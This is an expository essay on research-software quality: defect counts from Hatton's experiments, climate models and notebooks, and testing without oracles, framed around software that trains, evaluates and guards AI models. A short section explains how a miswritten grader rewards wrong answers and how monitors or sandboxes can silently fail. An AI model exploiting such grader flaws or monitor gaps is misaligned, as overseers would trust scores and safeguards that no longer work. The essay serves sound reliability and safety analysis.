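# Research Coding Culture and the Reliability of Safety-Critical AI Software

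## Research code and safety-critical software: the terms and the question

Research software is code that produces or supports research results, and researchers usually write it themselves. It ranges from a script that graphs a table of measurements to a climate model that a large team has maintained for twenty years. Software engineers have studied for decades how many mistakes such code contains and why its developers build it the way they do. Their findings now matter for artificial intelligence, because much of the software that trains, tests and guards advanced AI systems comes from organisations that grew out of research. Some of that software exists to catch dangerous behaviour in a model before it does damage. It matters in practice whether its developers built it like a laboratory script or like aircraft control software, but an outsider usually cannot tell which approach they took.

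### How a script becomes infrastructure

Whether a program counts as research software depends on the intent behind it. *Defining Research Software* (Gruenpeter et al.) distinguishes research software, which is created during the research process or for a research purpose, from "software in research", such as an operating system or a general library that scientists merely use. *Toward Research Software Categories* (Hasselbring, Druskat and colleagues, 2024) adopts this distinction and sorts research software by role. Some code is for modelling or analysis, some demonstrates a new technique, and some is infrastructure on which other research runs. A program's role can change over time.

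In most sciences, code is a means to an answer about something else. In computer science, the program is often the result as well as the tool, as Hasselbring, Katz and van Nieuwpoort (2026) point out in *Technology Research Software*. Their example is a prototype compiler. Another is a new method for training a language model, since the method hardly exists apart from the code that carries it out.

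They grade maturity on a nine-level scale of technology readiness, which runs from an observed principle (level 1) through validation in a laboratory (level 4) to a system with a record of real operation (level 9). ROAD, an anomaly detector for radio astronomy, began as AI research at level 4. It is now at level 7 because the Netherlands Institute for Radio Astronomy is working to install it in a telescope, where it will monitor the instrument's health. The data-analysis library pandas began as research code for financial data and is now a popular general tool. Under their guidelines, analysis code becomes infrastructure when several projects reuse it "without making essential changes". This can happen without any action by the code's author, and with only the tests the code already had. The people who depend on the code can include the staff who operate the infrastructure and train its users,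 and even the organisation's leadership, according to *Challenges in designing research infrastructure software in multi-stakeholder contexts* (2025).

*DLR Software Engineering Guidelines* (Schlauch, Meinel and Haupt, 2018) gives scientists at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) a working rule for this growth by defining four application classes.

| Class | Intended use | What the guidelines ask for |
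|---|---|---|
| 0 | Personal use on a small scale, such as a script for one publication | Whatever the institute itself decides |
| 1 | Use and further development by people other than the author | A traceable, reproducible version; a record of purpose, limits and known problems |
| 2 | Long-term development | Managed requirements, a documented architecture, a defined process, automated tests |
| 3 | Critical software and products, such as software for space missions | Active risk management, wider automated testing, structured reviews, traceable changes |

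The guidelines put risk first when choosing a class, and recommend class 3 for any program whose failure would badly hurt the institute, whatever its size or expected lifespan. They also recommend rechecking the class regularly. For a small program, the main developer is usually responsible for this and may not know that another group has come to rely on the program.

Much industrial software starts with a specification, a statement of what the program must do, and developers and testers then check the program against it. *Probing the Design Space* (2025) describes the alternative, exploratory programming, in which people write code to try out ideas for an open-ended goal that may change as they go. In *The Changing Nature of Computational Science Software*, Tu, Agrawal and Menzies (2020) looked for signs of this in the histories of scientific projects on GitHub, a site where developers store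 and share code. They reasoned that fixed requirements would push testing and repairs towards the end of a project. They found that both happened at a nearly constant rate throughout, and concluded that scientists usually do not settle requirements at the start. This inference is weak, because any commercial team that tests continuously would produce the same pattern.

Smith, Srinivasan and Shankar (2019), in *Debunking the Myth that Upfront Requirements are Infeasible for Scientific Computing Software*, deny that scientists have to start coding without a specification. They argue that researchers can "fake" the requirements document, writing it as if the requirements had been complete from the beginning, and can state requirements for a whole family of related programs. This argument concerns what researchers could do, so most may still start without a specification. Some do have one from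 the outset. Kehrer, Haines and colleagues (2025), in *Do Research Software Engineers and Software Engineering Researchers Speak the Same Language?*, note that software for a particle accelerator or a microscope often takes its requirements directly from the instrument.

### Defects, tests and safety-critical software

A defect is a mistake in code or configuration that can make a program behave wrongly. The standard glossary for software testers, which the testing company imbus reproduces, defines a defect more narrowly as a flaw where a product "does not meet its requirements or specifications". Taken strictly, that definition would make defects impossible in code that never had a specification, so the broader one suits research software better. Defect density is the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. It can mislead because a program that nobody has examined has no known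 defects and therefore a density of zero.

A silent error is a wrong result without a crash, a warning or a failed test. Suppose a script should average twelve monthly readings but, because of a mistake in a loop, averages only eleven. It prints a plausible number, which goes into the paper. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, a review of the research literature, warn that such subtle faults can survive in scientific code because the people who write it rarely test it systematically.

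To catch the slip, someone needs a test oracle, an independent way of knowing the correct output. The oracle can be a sum done by hand, an exact solution from a textbook, or a second program by a different author. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) treats a detailed specification as the ideal case, since a computer can then check outputs without human help. Research code often has no oracle because it is written to compute something that nobody yet knows.

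An oracle can also be wrong. *ASCEND* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for scientific computing, argues that a checking program demonstrates nothing by passing a correct run. It therefore tested its checker by planting typical defects and a few harmless changes in the software under test, to see whether the checker would reject the defects and accept the harmless changes.

Developers make such checks routine by automating them. A unit test runs one small piece of code, such as a single function, and compares its output with the expected output. A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that worked before. Neither can prove a program correct. *Software Testing*, in the software engineers' reference guide SWEBOK, defines testing as covering a finite set of cases from a usually infinite number. If a developer copies the expected output from the program itself,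 a regression test will pass even if that output is wrong.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before anyone uses it. A reviewer can often find errors without an oracle, for example by seeing that a loop stops a month early without knowing the true average. Some institutions also employ research software engineers, who build and maintain research software professionally, but most researchers who code are physicists or biologists by trade.

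Safety-critical software is software whose failure can cause serious harm. Under the software safety standard that NASA issued in 2022, software qualifies if it meets any of five criteria: it causes or contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage once a hazard has occurred, or detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action. Much of the list covers protective software, so a program that only monitors the pressure in a fuel tank and closes a valve can qualify, as can the program that fires the engine.

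By the same logic, the term also covers software that people rely on to detect or prevent harm from an AI system. Some cases are debatable, because NASA's standard ties the label to an analysis of specific hazards, and a wrong test score does not injure anyone by itself. But the score becomes part of a safeguard once someone uses it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Training pipelines, evaluation harnesses and safety tools

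A training pipeline is the chain of programs that turns data, tasks and rewards into a trained model. One important stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scored attempts. Developers prepare an RL environment, which combines a task (such as repairing a faulty program) with its surroundings and scoring code. The model attempts the task, often writing out its reasoning first (its chain of thought). A grader, which may be ordinary code or another model, scores the attempt to determine the reward. An update step then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats. Nobody can read every attempt, so developers rely on the grader to reward what they meant to reward. If it gives full marks to a certain kind of wrong answer, the pipeline trains the model to produce more of them. The average reward still rises, which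 misleads developers into thinking the model is improving, and users later receive a model with habits that nobody intended.

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model on test tasks, scores its outputs and reports the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), an engineering guide from the maker of the Claude models, describes a harness as supplying instructions and tools, running tasks in parallel, recording every step, grading the outputs and aggregating the scores. A grader can examine the transcript, a record of everything the model wrote and did, or the outcome, the state in which the model left its environment. The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. Developers use the scores to choose between models and to notice when a new version has lost an ability. Customers, regulators and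 other researchers use published scores to judge how capable or dangerous a model is. Errors in a harness can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. If the harness fails on long tasks and records each failure as the model's, the model looks weaker, which is the worse error in a test for dangerous abilities.

Safety tools are supposed to prevent a model from doing harm. Developers let a model run code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep programs from reaching outside systems. A monitor is a program or model that watches an AI system's outputs or actions, sometimes including its chain of thought, and flags or blocks some of them. People rely on these tools for the rare occasions when something goes wrong, so ordinary use provides little evidence that they work. A monitor that has lost its data feed raises no alarms, just like a working monitor when nothing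 is wrong. A hole in a sandbox may harm the owners of outside systems, and a failed monitor leaves its operators trusting a model they should have stopped. Developers often stack several layers of protection so that one might catch what another misses. In a common-cause failure, several layers fail at once because they share a weakness, such as the same faulty library.

These tools can also start as scripts and become infrastructure. Hasselbring, Druskat and colleagues suggest that safety analysis may be relevant for software that controls and monitors instruments, but not for proof-of-concept code. A monitor built as a demonstration for a paper moves from the second category to the first when it is used to safeguard a deployed model, and someone has to notice that change.

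### A causal chain and its rivals

The hypothesis connecting research culture to these tools is that researchers see themselves as discoverers and code as a means to that end, so they skip tests and reviews that a professional developer would regard as part of the job. On this account, the defects they miss as a result produce false results in science, and misleading scores or failed safeguards in AI.

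Parts of this explanation are plausible. GI and DE RSE's *template guideline for the efficient development of research software* (2025), a model policy from two German professional societies, describes most scientists who develop software as excellent researchers without training as developers. Many identify with their own discipline and follow their colleagues on engineering practice. Kehrer and colleagues report a practitioner working group's impression that many people who write research software would find the textbook catalogue of tests overwhelming, and excessive for a short-lived prototype. They use a few sample inputs and outputs instead. Yet the same practitioners say that research software engineers generally know they test too little. These are the judgments of experienced people, and they fit several other explanations about as well.

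Lack of training is the obvious explanation. Bajraktari, Binder and Vogelsang interviewed researchers about how they develop software. In *Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024), they attribute the software's ad hoc character to the fact that most of the people who write it never trained in software engineering. Someone who has never heard of a regression test will leave it out, whatever their self-image.

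The cause may instead be a shortage of time, money or credit. Ernst, Awon and colleagues (2026), in *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software*, link unsystematic development with the urgency to publish, and Kanewala and Bieman list a lack of management and budget support among the obstacles to testing. If careers depend on new findings and hardly at all on the code behind them, even a researcher who cares a great deal about good engineering may not practise it.

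The problems are also hard. Ernst and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, list five kinds of knowledge that go into a program such as a climate model: knowledge of the real world, of theory, of software, of how to run and test the program, and of how to operate it in practice. Few people have all five. A professional engineer doing the researcher's job might make just as many mistakes, though perhaps different ones.

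Existing classifications do not settle the matter. Kanewala and Bieman separate testing problems that come from the nature of scientific software from those that come from cultural differences between scientists and software engineers. But their cultural group includes a lack of training, a lack of budget, and a preference for scientific results over code quality, and only the preference resembles self-image.

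Familiar explanations may also be weaker than they look. Tu and colleagues checked published beliefs about scientific programming against their GitHub data, and came to doubt that a lack of formal training holds scientists back or that scientists place a low value on software. The data don't fully support these doubts. The selected projects had several developers, more than one release and over a year of history, which excludes scripts written by one person, where one would expect the worst practice. The measures of value included how many people had bookmarked or copied a project. Still, Tu and colleagues set a good example by stating what each belief would predict before they looked at the data.

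Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. A paper retracted because of a coding error shows that a defect can produce a false result, but not how its author saw the job. A survey in which scientists call themselves researchers first is not evidence that their code is worse. A test of the link from self-image to practice would ideally compare people with similar training, time and funding who see their work differently. A test of the link from practice to undetected defects would ideally compare similar programs with and without tests or review, and count defects in a way that does not depend on those tests. The link from defects to consequences needs cases in which someone repaired the defect and the result changed, or the safeguard began to work. If three links each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, there would be about an even chance that all three held.

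The later links can hold even if the first does not. An undetected defect in a grader or monitor does the same damage however its author sees their work, but the remedy depends on the cause. Courses would help if researchers do not know how to test. Budgets and career rewards would help if they know how but have no reason to do it. If the problem is how they see their work, a laboratory might do better to assign the code to people who consider it their job.

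## How many defects scientific software contains

Much of the evidence on defects in scientific software comes from the two T-experiments, run between 1990 and 1994 by Les Hatton, a software engineer who had worked on seismic programs. In T1, he examined code from many industries without running it. In T2, he ran programs from a single industry and compared their output.

### T1: checking five million lines without running them

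The T1 experiment in *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) used two analysis tools to search source code for misuses of the programming language that would probably make a program fail in some circumstances. Examples include using a variable before giving it a value and passing a function the wrong number of inputs. Compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run, often miss such mistakes.

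The sample contained 55 Fortran packages (3.3 million lines) and 68 C packages (1.9 million lines). Most came from companies, and the rest came from government agencies and universities. All the packages were in regular use, and their developers considered them fully tested. Some were not strictly scientific, since the C packages included insurance and database software.

About one in every seven calls to a Fortran routine had mismatched inputs, compared with one in every 37 calls in C. Hatton called one nuclear engineering package a "very expensive random number generator". It had 140 defects per thousand lines, after he weighted each defect by how likely it was to cause a failure.

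The overall rate is harder to state because Hatton's publications disagree. His earlier summary, *The Quality And Reliability Of Scientific Software* (1993), even reverses the ranking of the two languages.

| Where the figure appears | C, defects per 1,000 lines | Fortran, defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 abstract | 12.5 (one per 80 lines) | 7.7 (one per 130 lines) |
| 1997 paper, results | 4.9 (one per 205 lines) | 11.6 (one per 86 lines) |
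| 1997 paper, conclusions | about 8 | about 12 |

The two Fortran figures from 1997 agree, but the two C figures do not. The 1993 figures count every defect the tools could detect, while the 1997 figures count only serious ones. This could explain why the C rate fell, but not why the Fortran rate rose. The pair in the 1997 conclusions also looks a lot like the 1993 pair with the languages swapped, so the 1997 text may include an old number by mistake, though that is a guess. Hatton's later *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* gives around 8 per thousand lines for the whole study. It seems safe to say that T1 found between 5 and 12 detectable defects per thousand lines, but not which language was worse.

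Hatton saw no relation between a program's defect rate and the field it came from or how critical its job was. This is only weak evidence against the idea that scientists write unusually bad code, because he did not directly compare researchers' code with professional developers' code.

Many of these defects never cause a failure because the code never runs under the conditions that would trigger them. Hatton says "we don't know" how the T1 rate relates to actual failures. His indirect evidence for a link is an air-traffic control system that its developers had tested very thoroughly, and which had far fewer serious defects of this type than the average package. But this is one system, and a careful team might well produce fewer defects of every type even if one type doesn't predict another.

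### T2: nine programs, one set of data

To find out how defects affect results, Hatton needed several separately written programs that should all give the same answer. Scientists rarely have these, because they tend to share code. Oil exploration was an exception, because competing companies had each written their own Fortran software in secret, much of it following the same published mathematics. Survey ships record echoes from the rock under the seabed, and this software turns the recordings into a picture that geologists use to decide where to drill.

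Hatton and his collaborator Andy Roberts tested nine packages, typically of about 750,000 lines each. They gave every package the same recordings and wrote a 46-page document that fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting. The main sequence had 14 published algorithms, each working on the output of the one before, and the experimenters compared the nine sets of results after every step. They also ran 20 proprietary algorithms as side branches.

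After the data had been read from tape, the packages agreed to within 0.001 per cent, about the limit of the arithmetic they used. They differed by around 8 per cent at the fourth comparison point and by 30 to 100 per cent between the sixth and the tenth. A step that compressed the data reduced the spread to about 20 per cent, but it was back near 100 per cent in the picture a geologist would see, so agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one or two. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) reproduces the abstract of the 1994 report on the experiment, which gives the growth as about 1 per cent for every 4,000 lines of code. This is a rough average, because the disagreement grew unevenly. At that rate, the packages would differ by 5 per cent, roughly the smallest difference the eye can notice, after 20,000 lines, or about four processing steps.

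Hatton names one defect, the off-by-one mistake, in which a program starts counting from the wrong place in a list and every value lands one position early or late. It shifted recordings by one or two time samples, in different packages and at different stages. He removed these shifts before calculating the disagreement, so the percentages exclude them. The first step, a simple conversion between number formats, exposed subtle mistakes in two packages, which their developers confirmed. Several times he also took an obvious discrepancy back to the developers. Each time they found a long-standing defect, and correcting it removed the discrepancy.

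Those repairs are the best evidence in either experiment because they connect a particular defect to a particular wrong result, but they don't account for all of the disagreement. Hatton rules out the hardware and compilers as the main cause, since a single package gave results that agreed to four figures when moved between machines. Legitimate differences in how programmers turned the same mathematics into code are harder to rule out. Seismic processing involves solving equations in which a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the answer, so two defensible versions might give different results. The proprietary algorithms, which had looser specifications, disagreed two to seven times as much as the published ones. Defects clearly contributed to the disagreement, but their share of it is unknown.

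For the companies, this was a large-scale silent error. Geologists relied on two or three significant figures for some deductions. The nine pictures suggested different but equally believable rock formations, and Hatton estimated that the choice between them could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. Yet every company had a recognisable quality system and a written testing policy, and seismic software had done better than average in T1. Because these were professional products, T2 is poor evidence about researchers' habits in particular.

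Wilson pairs it with a 2019 comparison by Malik and colleagues of five programs that map the seafloor from sonar echoes. Maps that different programs made from the same data often differed by more than 5 decibels, or about a factor of three in echo intensity. The developers traced some of the differences to scientific assumptions and others to methods of calculation. A disagreement between programs therefore needs explaining, but the cause is not necessarily a defect. Agreement doesn't prove that the programs are correct either, since independent programmers sometimes make the same mistake.

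### Defect density and why it is hard to compare

Most other research relies on defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. In *High-Integrity Software, Computation and the Scientific Method*, a talk to builders of control systems for physics laboratories, Hatton (2011) put published densities on a single scale. He considered a density below 1 over a program's whole lifetime low, and 1 to 10 average.

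| Software | Defects per 1,000 executable lines |
|---|---|
| NASA Space Shuttle software | 0.1 |
| Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) | 0.14 |
| Several commercial systems in C | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Tcl-Tk (a programming tool) | 0.9 |
| NAG library of numerical routines, in Fortran | 2.1 |
| A medical application in C++ | 5.1 |
| Communications software in Ada | 7 |
| NASA software in Fortran | 8 |

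Scientific code is in the worse half of this table, but so are medical and communications software. The two NASA entries differ by a factor of eighty, which suggests that a program's purpose and the money spent on checking it matter more than which organisation wrote it. Hatton does not describe the Fortran programs, so it is unclear whether researchers wrote them.

The figures are also much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. A few slides later, Hatton breaks down the defects found in the NAG library over 25 years. They total at least 1,293 in about 266,000 executable lines, or 4.9 per thousand, which is more than twice the figure on his scale. The two numbers probably cover different periods. The figure for Linux also varies. Oil IT Journal's *Hatton on forensic software engineering*, a report of a 2005 talk, gives 0.5 instead of 0.14. The kernel may have improved in the six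 years between the two figures, or the counting methods may have differed.

Lines of code are an unreliable unit. In T1 only 53 per cent of Fortran lines were executable, and the rest were comments, blanks and similar lines, so counting every line would nearly halve a program's measured defect density. Defect counts also vary, because some authors count all defects ever found, others count only those reported after release, and some leave out trivial ones.

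The number of users strongly affects how many defects are found, because many defects appear only under rare conditions. Ince, Hatton and Graham-Cumming, in *The case for open computer programs*, cite an IBM study in which a third of the failures took more than 5,000 years of running time to first appear. A program with a million users reaches that total in a couple of days. A program that only one laboratory runs will probably never reach it, so such defects are not counted.

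### Three climate models

These problems became pressing with climate models, which are large, old, written mainly by scientists and important to public policy. Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012), in *Assessing climate model software quality*, examined two full climate models and an ocean model from leading centres, which they kept anonymous. They compared these with well-known open-source projects, including the Apache web server and VTK, a toolkit for scientific visualisation.

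They counted defects in two ways. First, they counted the reports that each project had labelled as defects and marked as fixed. Second, they searched developers' notes on code changes for words such as "bug" and "fix", which also caught repairs that nobody had formally reported. They tried three rules for deciding which version of the program each defect belonged to. The table gives the median defect densities under some of these choices.

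| Project | Repairs within six months of a release | Reports within six months of a release | Repairs between one release and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean model | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Climate model A | 1.17 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Climate model B | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Apache | 3.59 | 0.76 | 12.50 |
| VTK | 1.22 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The climate models have a much lower defect density than Apache and about the same as VTK, or higher than VTK if only formal reports count. They also compare well with published figures for commercial software, which in Pipitone and Easterbrook's list range from 0.8 for an air-traffic control system to 30 for ordinary development at IBM. Taken at face value, this is a remarkable result for software written mostly by people who are not software engineers.

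The Shape of Code's *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012) accepts the numbers but draws the opposite conclusion. The blog post argues that the easiest way to get a low defect density is not to look very hard for defects. Millions of people use Apache and in effect test it, while a climate model typically runs at one site. Climate models also lack a test oracle, so their users have trouble recognising a wrong answer.

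The number of users cannot be the whole explanation, because VTK also has many thousands of users and its defect density is as low as the climate models'. Reporting habits seem to matter as well, since VTK's developers made over a hundred times as many repairs as their formal reports would suggest.

Pipitone and Easterbrook had largely anticipated the criticism. Their possible explanations for the low defect densities include the modellers' expertise and careful review, but also the narrow range of settings in which people run the models and a habit of living with defects that don't affect the science. They add that centres willing to take part may care more about quality than others. They write that defect density is "effectively meaningless" for comparing products unless testing effort, user numbers and reporting habits are similar. Their own data support this, since Apache's median density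 ranges from 0.27 to 12.5 depending on the counting method. The study is decent evidence that climate models are not full of defects that users keep running into, but it cannot rule out defects that nobody has noticed.

### Notebooks and published code

T1 and the climate study both covered mature packages. The code behind an ordinary paper is usually smaller and newer, and much of it is now in computational notebooks, documents that mix code, text and results. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) collected 518 code repositories from the papers *Nature* published in 2024. They picked 19 notebooks written in Jupyter, the most common notebook system, and tried to run them as another scientist would, following the instructions and spending up to an hour on problems other than software setup.

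Two notebooks ran and gave the expected results, and two more might have done so with more time. Missing data files caused 11 of the 15 failures, and missing or incompatible software libraries caused the other four. Because the sample is so small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 33 per cent, but even 33 per cent would be low for a prestigious journal.

Kashiwa and colleagues also cite a much larger study by Pimentel and colleagues, which covered more than 800,000 general-purpose notebooks. Only 24 per cent ran from start to finish, and 4 per cent gave the same results as before, so about five in six of the notebooks that finished gave different results.

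These figures don't measure defect rates. A notebook that stops because a file is missing has failed visibly, but its calculations may be correct. A changed result is more worrying, though random numbers or a newer version of a library can cause one without any mistake in the analysis. A notebook with a silent error can also reproduce the same wrong number every time. Still, a failed re-run takes away the chance for someone else to check the work.

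The rest of the study measured features that make mistakes more likely and harder to notice. In 42 per cent of the notebooks, a block of at least ten lines appeared three or more times, nearly unchanged. Authors often copied a whole notebook to use it on a new dataset. Any defect in the original is copied too, and someone who fixes it in one copy has to remember to fix the others.

Kashiwa and colleagues also analysed mutation, meaning changes to a variable after the program has first defined it. Mutation was about as frequent in scientific notebooks as in other Python code, but more spread out. Variables stayed in use for an average of 39 lines, compared with five in a set of popular Python libraries. Jupyter users can run the pieces of a notebook in any order, so a distant change can affect a result without being visible near it. This could plausibly cause silent errors, but the study did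 not check whether the notebooks' results were right.

### Soergel's estimate of wrong results

None of these measurements gives the number a reader of a paper would most like to have, which is the chance that its results are wrong because of a defect. Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, tried to estimate it by multiplying five factors:

defects affecting a result = lines of code × share of lines that run × defects per line × chance that a defect meaningfully changes the result × chance that the wrong result looks plausible

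The last factor is there because a scientist who sees an absurd result will go looking for the cause.

Soergel's main example is a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis with 100,000 lines of code, of which 20 per cent run. At 10 defects per thousand lines, those 20,000 lines contain 200 defects. If one in ten meaningfully changes the result, and one in ten of those gives a plausible answer, two remain. Soergel concludes that a wrong output is effectively certain. His second example is a very carefully tested program of 1,000 lines, all of which run, with one defect per thousand lines. The chance that a defect meaningfully changes the result is again 10 per cent, but the chance that the result is plausible rises to 50 per cent, because testing has already removed the defects that give absurd results. That leaves 0.05 defects, or about a 5 per cent chance of a wrong output.

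"Effectively certain" is a little too strong even on his own inputs, because an average of two defects per analysis still leaves some analyses with none. If defects occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the average number. For N = 2, the chance is 86 per cent. The same formula gives the chance when one or two of the guesses change.

| Inputs | Average number of defects affecting the result | Chance of a wrong output |
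|---|---|---|
| Large analysis, Soergel's guesses | 2 | 86% |
| 1 defect per 1,000 lines instead of 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5% of defects change the result instead of 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% of defects change the result | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 defect per 1,000 lines, and 1% change the result | 0.02 | 2% |
| Half of wrong results look plausible instead of 10% | 10 | over 99% |
| Small program, Soergel's guesses | 0.05 | 5% |
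| Small program with 10 defects per 1,000 lines | 0.5 | 39% |

Each of these inputs is defensible, yet the estimates they produce range from 2 per cent to near certainty. Soergel himself calls his factors "rank speculation".

Some of Soergel's guesses are better than others. The share of lines that run is easy to measure, and his guess of 20 per cent happens to match T2, which ran about 150,000 of each package's 750,000 lines. His guess of ten defects per thousand lines is at the top of Hatton's average range, but below the 15 to 50 that Soergel quotes as an industry average.

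The line count is more doubtful. By Soergel's figures, a graduate student writes 1,000 to 10,000 lines for a typical study, so most of the 100,000 lines must come from packages that many other people use and have had a chance to correct. He replies that wide use doesn't guarantee correctness, since mistakes in BLOSUM62, a table of scores that biologists everywhere use to compare proteins, went unnoticed for 15 years. But the paper he cites for this is titled "BLOSUM62 miscalculations improve search performance", so a defect does not necessarily make results worse.

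The main disagreement is about how often a defect matters. Soergel thinks software is brittle, so that a wrong sign or a mismatched column corrupts every data point and turns the output into noise. The Shape of Code calls software "remarkably fault-tolerant", and a climate modeller told Pipitone and Easterbrook much the same about climate models, in which energy has many routes from one part of the system to another. Individual cases support both views. The off-by-one defects in T2 shifted whole recordings. But when Graham-Cumming checked the British Meteorological Office's historical temperature records, he found mistakes that changed average temperatures for Australia and New Zealand by at most 0.2°C in some years before 1900, and Ince and colleagues say that the data sets as a whole were not seriously wrong. The IBM study also suggests that many defects are triggered so rarely that a single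 analysis would almost never encounter them. The 2005 report in Oil IT Journal says that 5 to 10 per cent of defects significantly affect a system's results or behaviour, which is close to Soergel's guess, but it gives no source for the figure.

Another assumption, that defects occur independently, is probably wrong. In the NAG library, 78 per cent of components had no known defects in 25 years, while a few had more than seven. If defects cluster in the same way across research projects, an average of two per analysis could mean that one analysis in five has ten defects and the rest have none. Only about 20 per cent of outputs would then be wrong.

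### More defects, or defects with unknown effects?

The evidence does not show whether research code has more defects than other code, because the studies that count defects mostly cover long-lived packages and leave out the scripts behind ordinary papers. Studies of those scripts have found failed re-runs and signs of untidy code, but have not counted mistakes.

There is a stronger case that the effects of defects are unknown. Hatton complains that researchers have put great effort into measuring defect density and very little into the harder problem of how defects affect a program's output. T2 is still the most thorough attempt in this literature to measure those effects, and it required nine independent programs, four years and the cooperation of competing companies. It found effects large enough to change a drilling decision, even though the software had better quality control than most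 laboratories' software.

A fair comparison of research and professional code would require searching both equally hard for defects. One could run the same analysis tools on programs of similar size, age and purpose, some written by researchers and some by professional developers. One could then pay independent programmers to rewrite a random sample of each and trace every difference in output to its cause. This second step would be expensive, but it would replace two of Soergel's guesses with measurements.

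## Why defects in research code go unnoticed

When a program crashes, the programmer knows that something is wrong, but a silent error goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it. Most research groups cannot compare competing programs as Hatton did in T2, so they need another way to tell whether a result is right.

### The oracle problem

Someone testing a payroll program can work out one employee's pay by hand and compare it with the output. A scientist simulating the ocean fifty years from now can't do this, because the point of the simulation is to produce a number nobody has. Software engineers call a way of telling whether output is correct a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

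In the review by Kanewala and Bieman, 30 per cent of the 62 studies reported that testing was difficult because testers could not easily tell whether the output was correct. The correct answer may be unknown, and some models have no single correct output, only a range that an expert would accept. Computers also round numbers, so a tester has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and a generous tolerance lets small defects through. One experiment in the review found that a tighter tolerance caught more of them.

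Even an obviously wrong result may not lead anyone to the defect. Hannay, Langtangen and colleagues, in *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?*, point out that the mistake could be in the code, the scientific model or the mathematical approximation, which has an error of unknown size. If a simulated flood arrives a day late, the cause may be a misplaced index or a poor theory of how soil absorbs water. Kanewala and Bieman mention scientists who thought they needed to change the physics or invent a new algorithm, and later found small mistakes in the code. They also report that scientists tend to treat the code and the model as one thing, so they test the theory rather than look for programming mistakes.

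### Checking a result without knowing the answer

Researchers can still check properties that any correct answer must have. Suppose two identical metal blocks touch inside an insulated box. One starts at 80 degrees and the other at 0, and heat flows between them at a rate of 0.25 times the temperature difference per minute. A simple program takes one-minute steps. In the first step, it moves a quarter of the difference, or 20 degrees, from the hot block to the cold one, which leaves them at 60 and 20.

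One defective version of the program updates the hot block first and then uses its new temperature, 60, to work out how much the cold block gains. Because of this overwriting defect, the cold block gains 15 degrees instead of 20, so the output is 60 and 15. In another defective version, the programmer has typed 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the output is 64 and 16. Both outputs look reasonable, since the hot block has cooled and the cold one has warmed.

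One test is to run a special case with a known answer. If both blocks start at 40 degrees, their temperatures should not change. Both defective programs pass, because with no temperature difference there is no heat to move.

No heat can leave the box, so by conservation of heat the two temperatures should always add up to 80. Checking the sum catches the overwriting defect, which gives 75, but not the mistyped constant, which gives 80.

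In a **metamorphic test**, the tester runs the program twice and checks how the output changes when the input does. Swapping the starting temperatures should swap the results. The program with the overwriting defect fails this test because it gives 20 and 65 instead of 15 and 60, but the mistyped program passes. Doubling the starting temperatures should double the results, and both defective programs pass that test.

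A **convergence test** checks whether shorter time steps bring the output closer to the exact answer at a predictable rate. For this method, halving the step should roughly halve the error. The blocks are simple enough to have an exact solution, which gives a temperature difference of 80 × e^(−0.5), or 48.52 degrees, after one minute.

| Steps in the minute | Correct program | Error | Mistyped program | Error |
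|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.00 | 8.52 too low | 48.00 | 0.52 too low |
| 2 | 45.00 | 3.52 too low | 51.20 | 2.68 too high |
| 4 | 46.89 | 1.63 too low | 52.49 | 3.97 too high |
| 8 | 47.74 | 0.78 too low | 53.07 | 4.55 too high |

The correct program's error roughly halves each time, while the mistyped program's result moves further from the right answer. But with a single step, the mistyped program is much more accurate, so a researcher who compared one run with one measurement would prefer it. The convergence test doesn't catch the overwriting defect, because the error in the temperature difference still shrinks at the expected rate.

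| Check | Overwriting defect | Mistyped constant |
|---|---|---|
| Equal temperatures stay equal | Missed | Missed |
| Temperatures add up to 80 | Caught | Missed |
| Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs | Caught | Missed |
| Doubling the inputs doubles the outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Convergence to the exact answer | Missed | Caught |

No single check catches both defects. The tolerance also matters, because the overwriting defect loses less when the simulation takes more steps. With two half-minute steps, it loses 2.2 degrees instead of 5, and with enough steps the loss would be small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

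*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced a way to build new tests from ones a program has already passed. In its simplest example, a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search, but a defect makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly finds 25 at position 6 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. If a tester then searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, the program reports both as missing. Another of its examples tests a route-finding program by swapping the start and the destination. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance should stay the same, and the tester doesn't need to know what it is.

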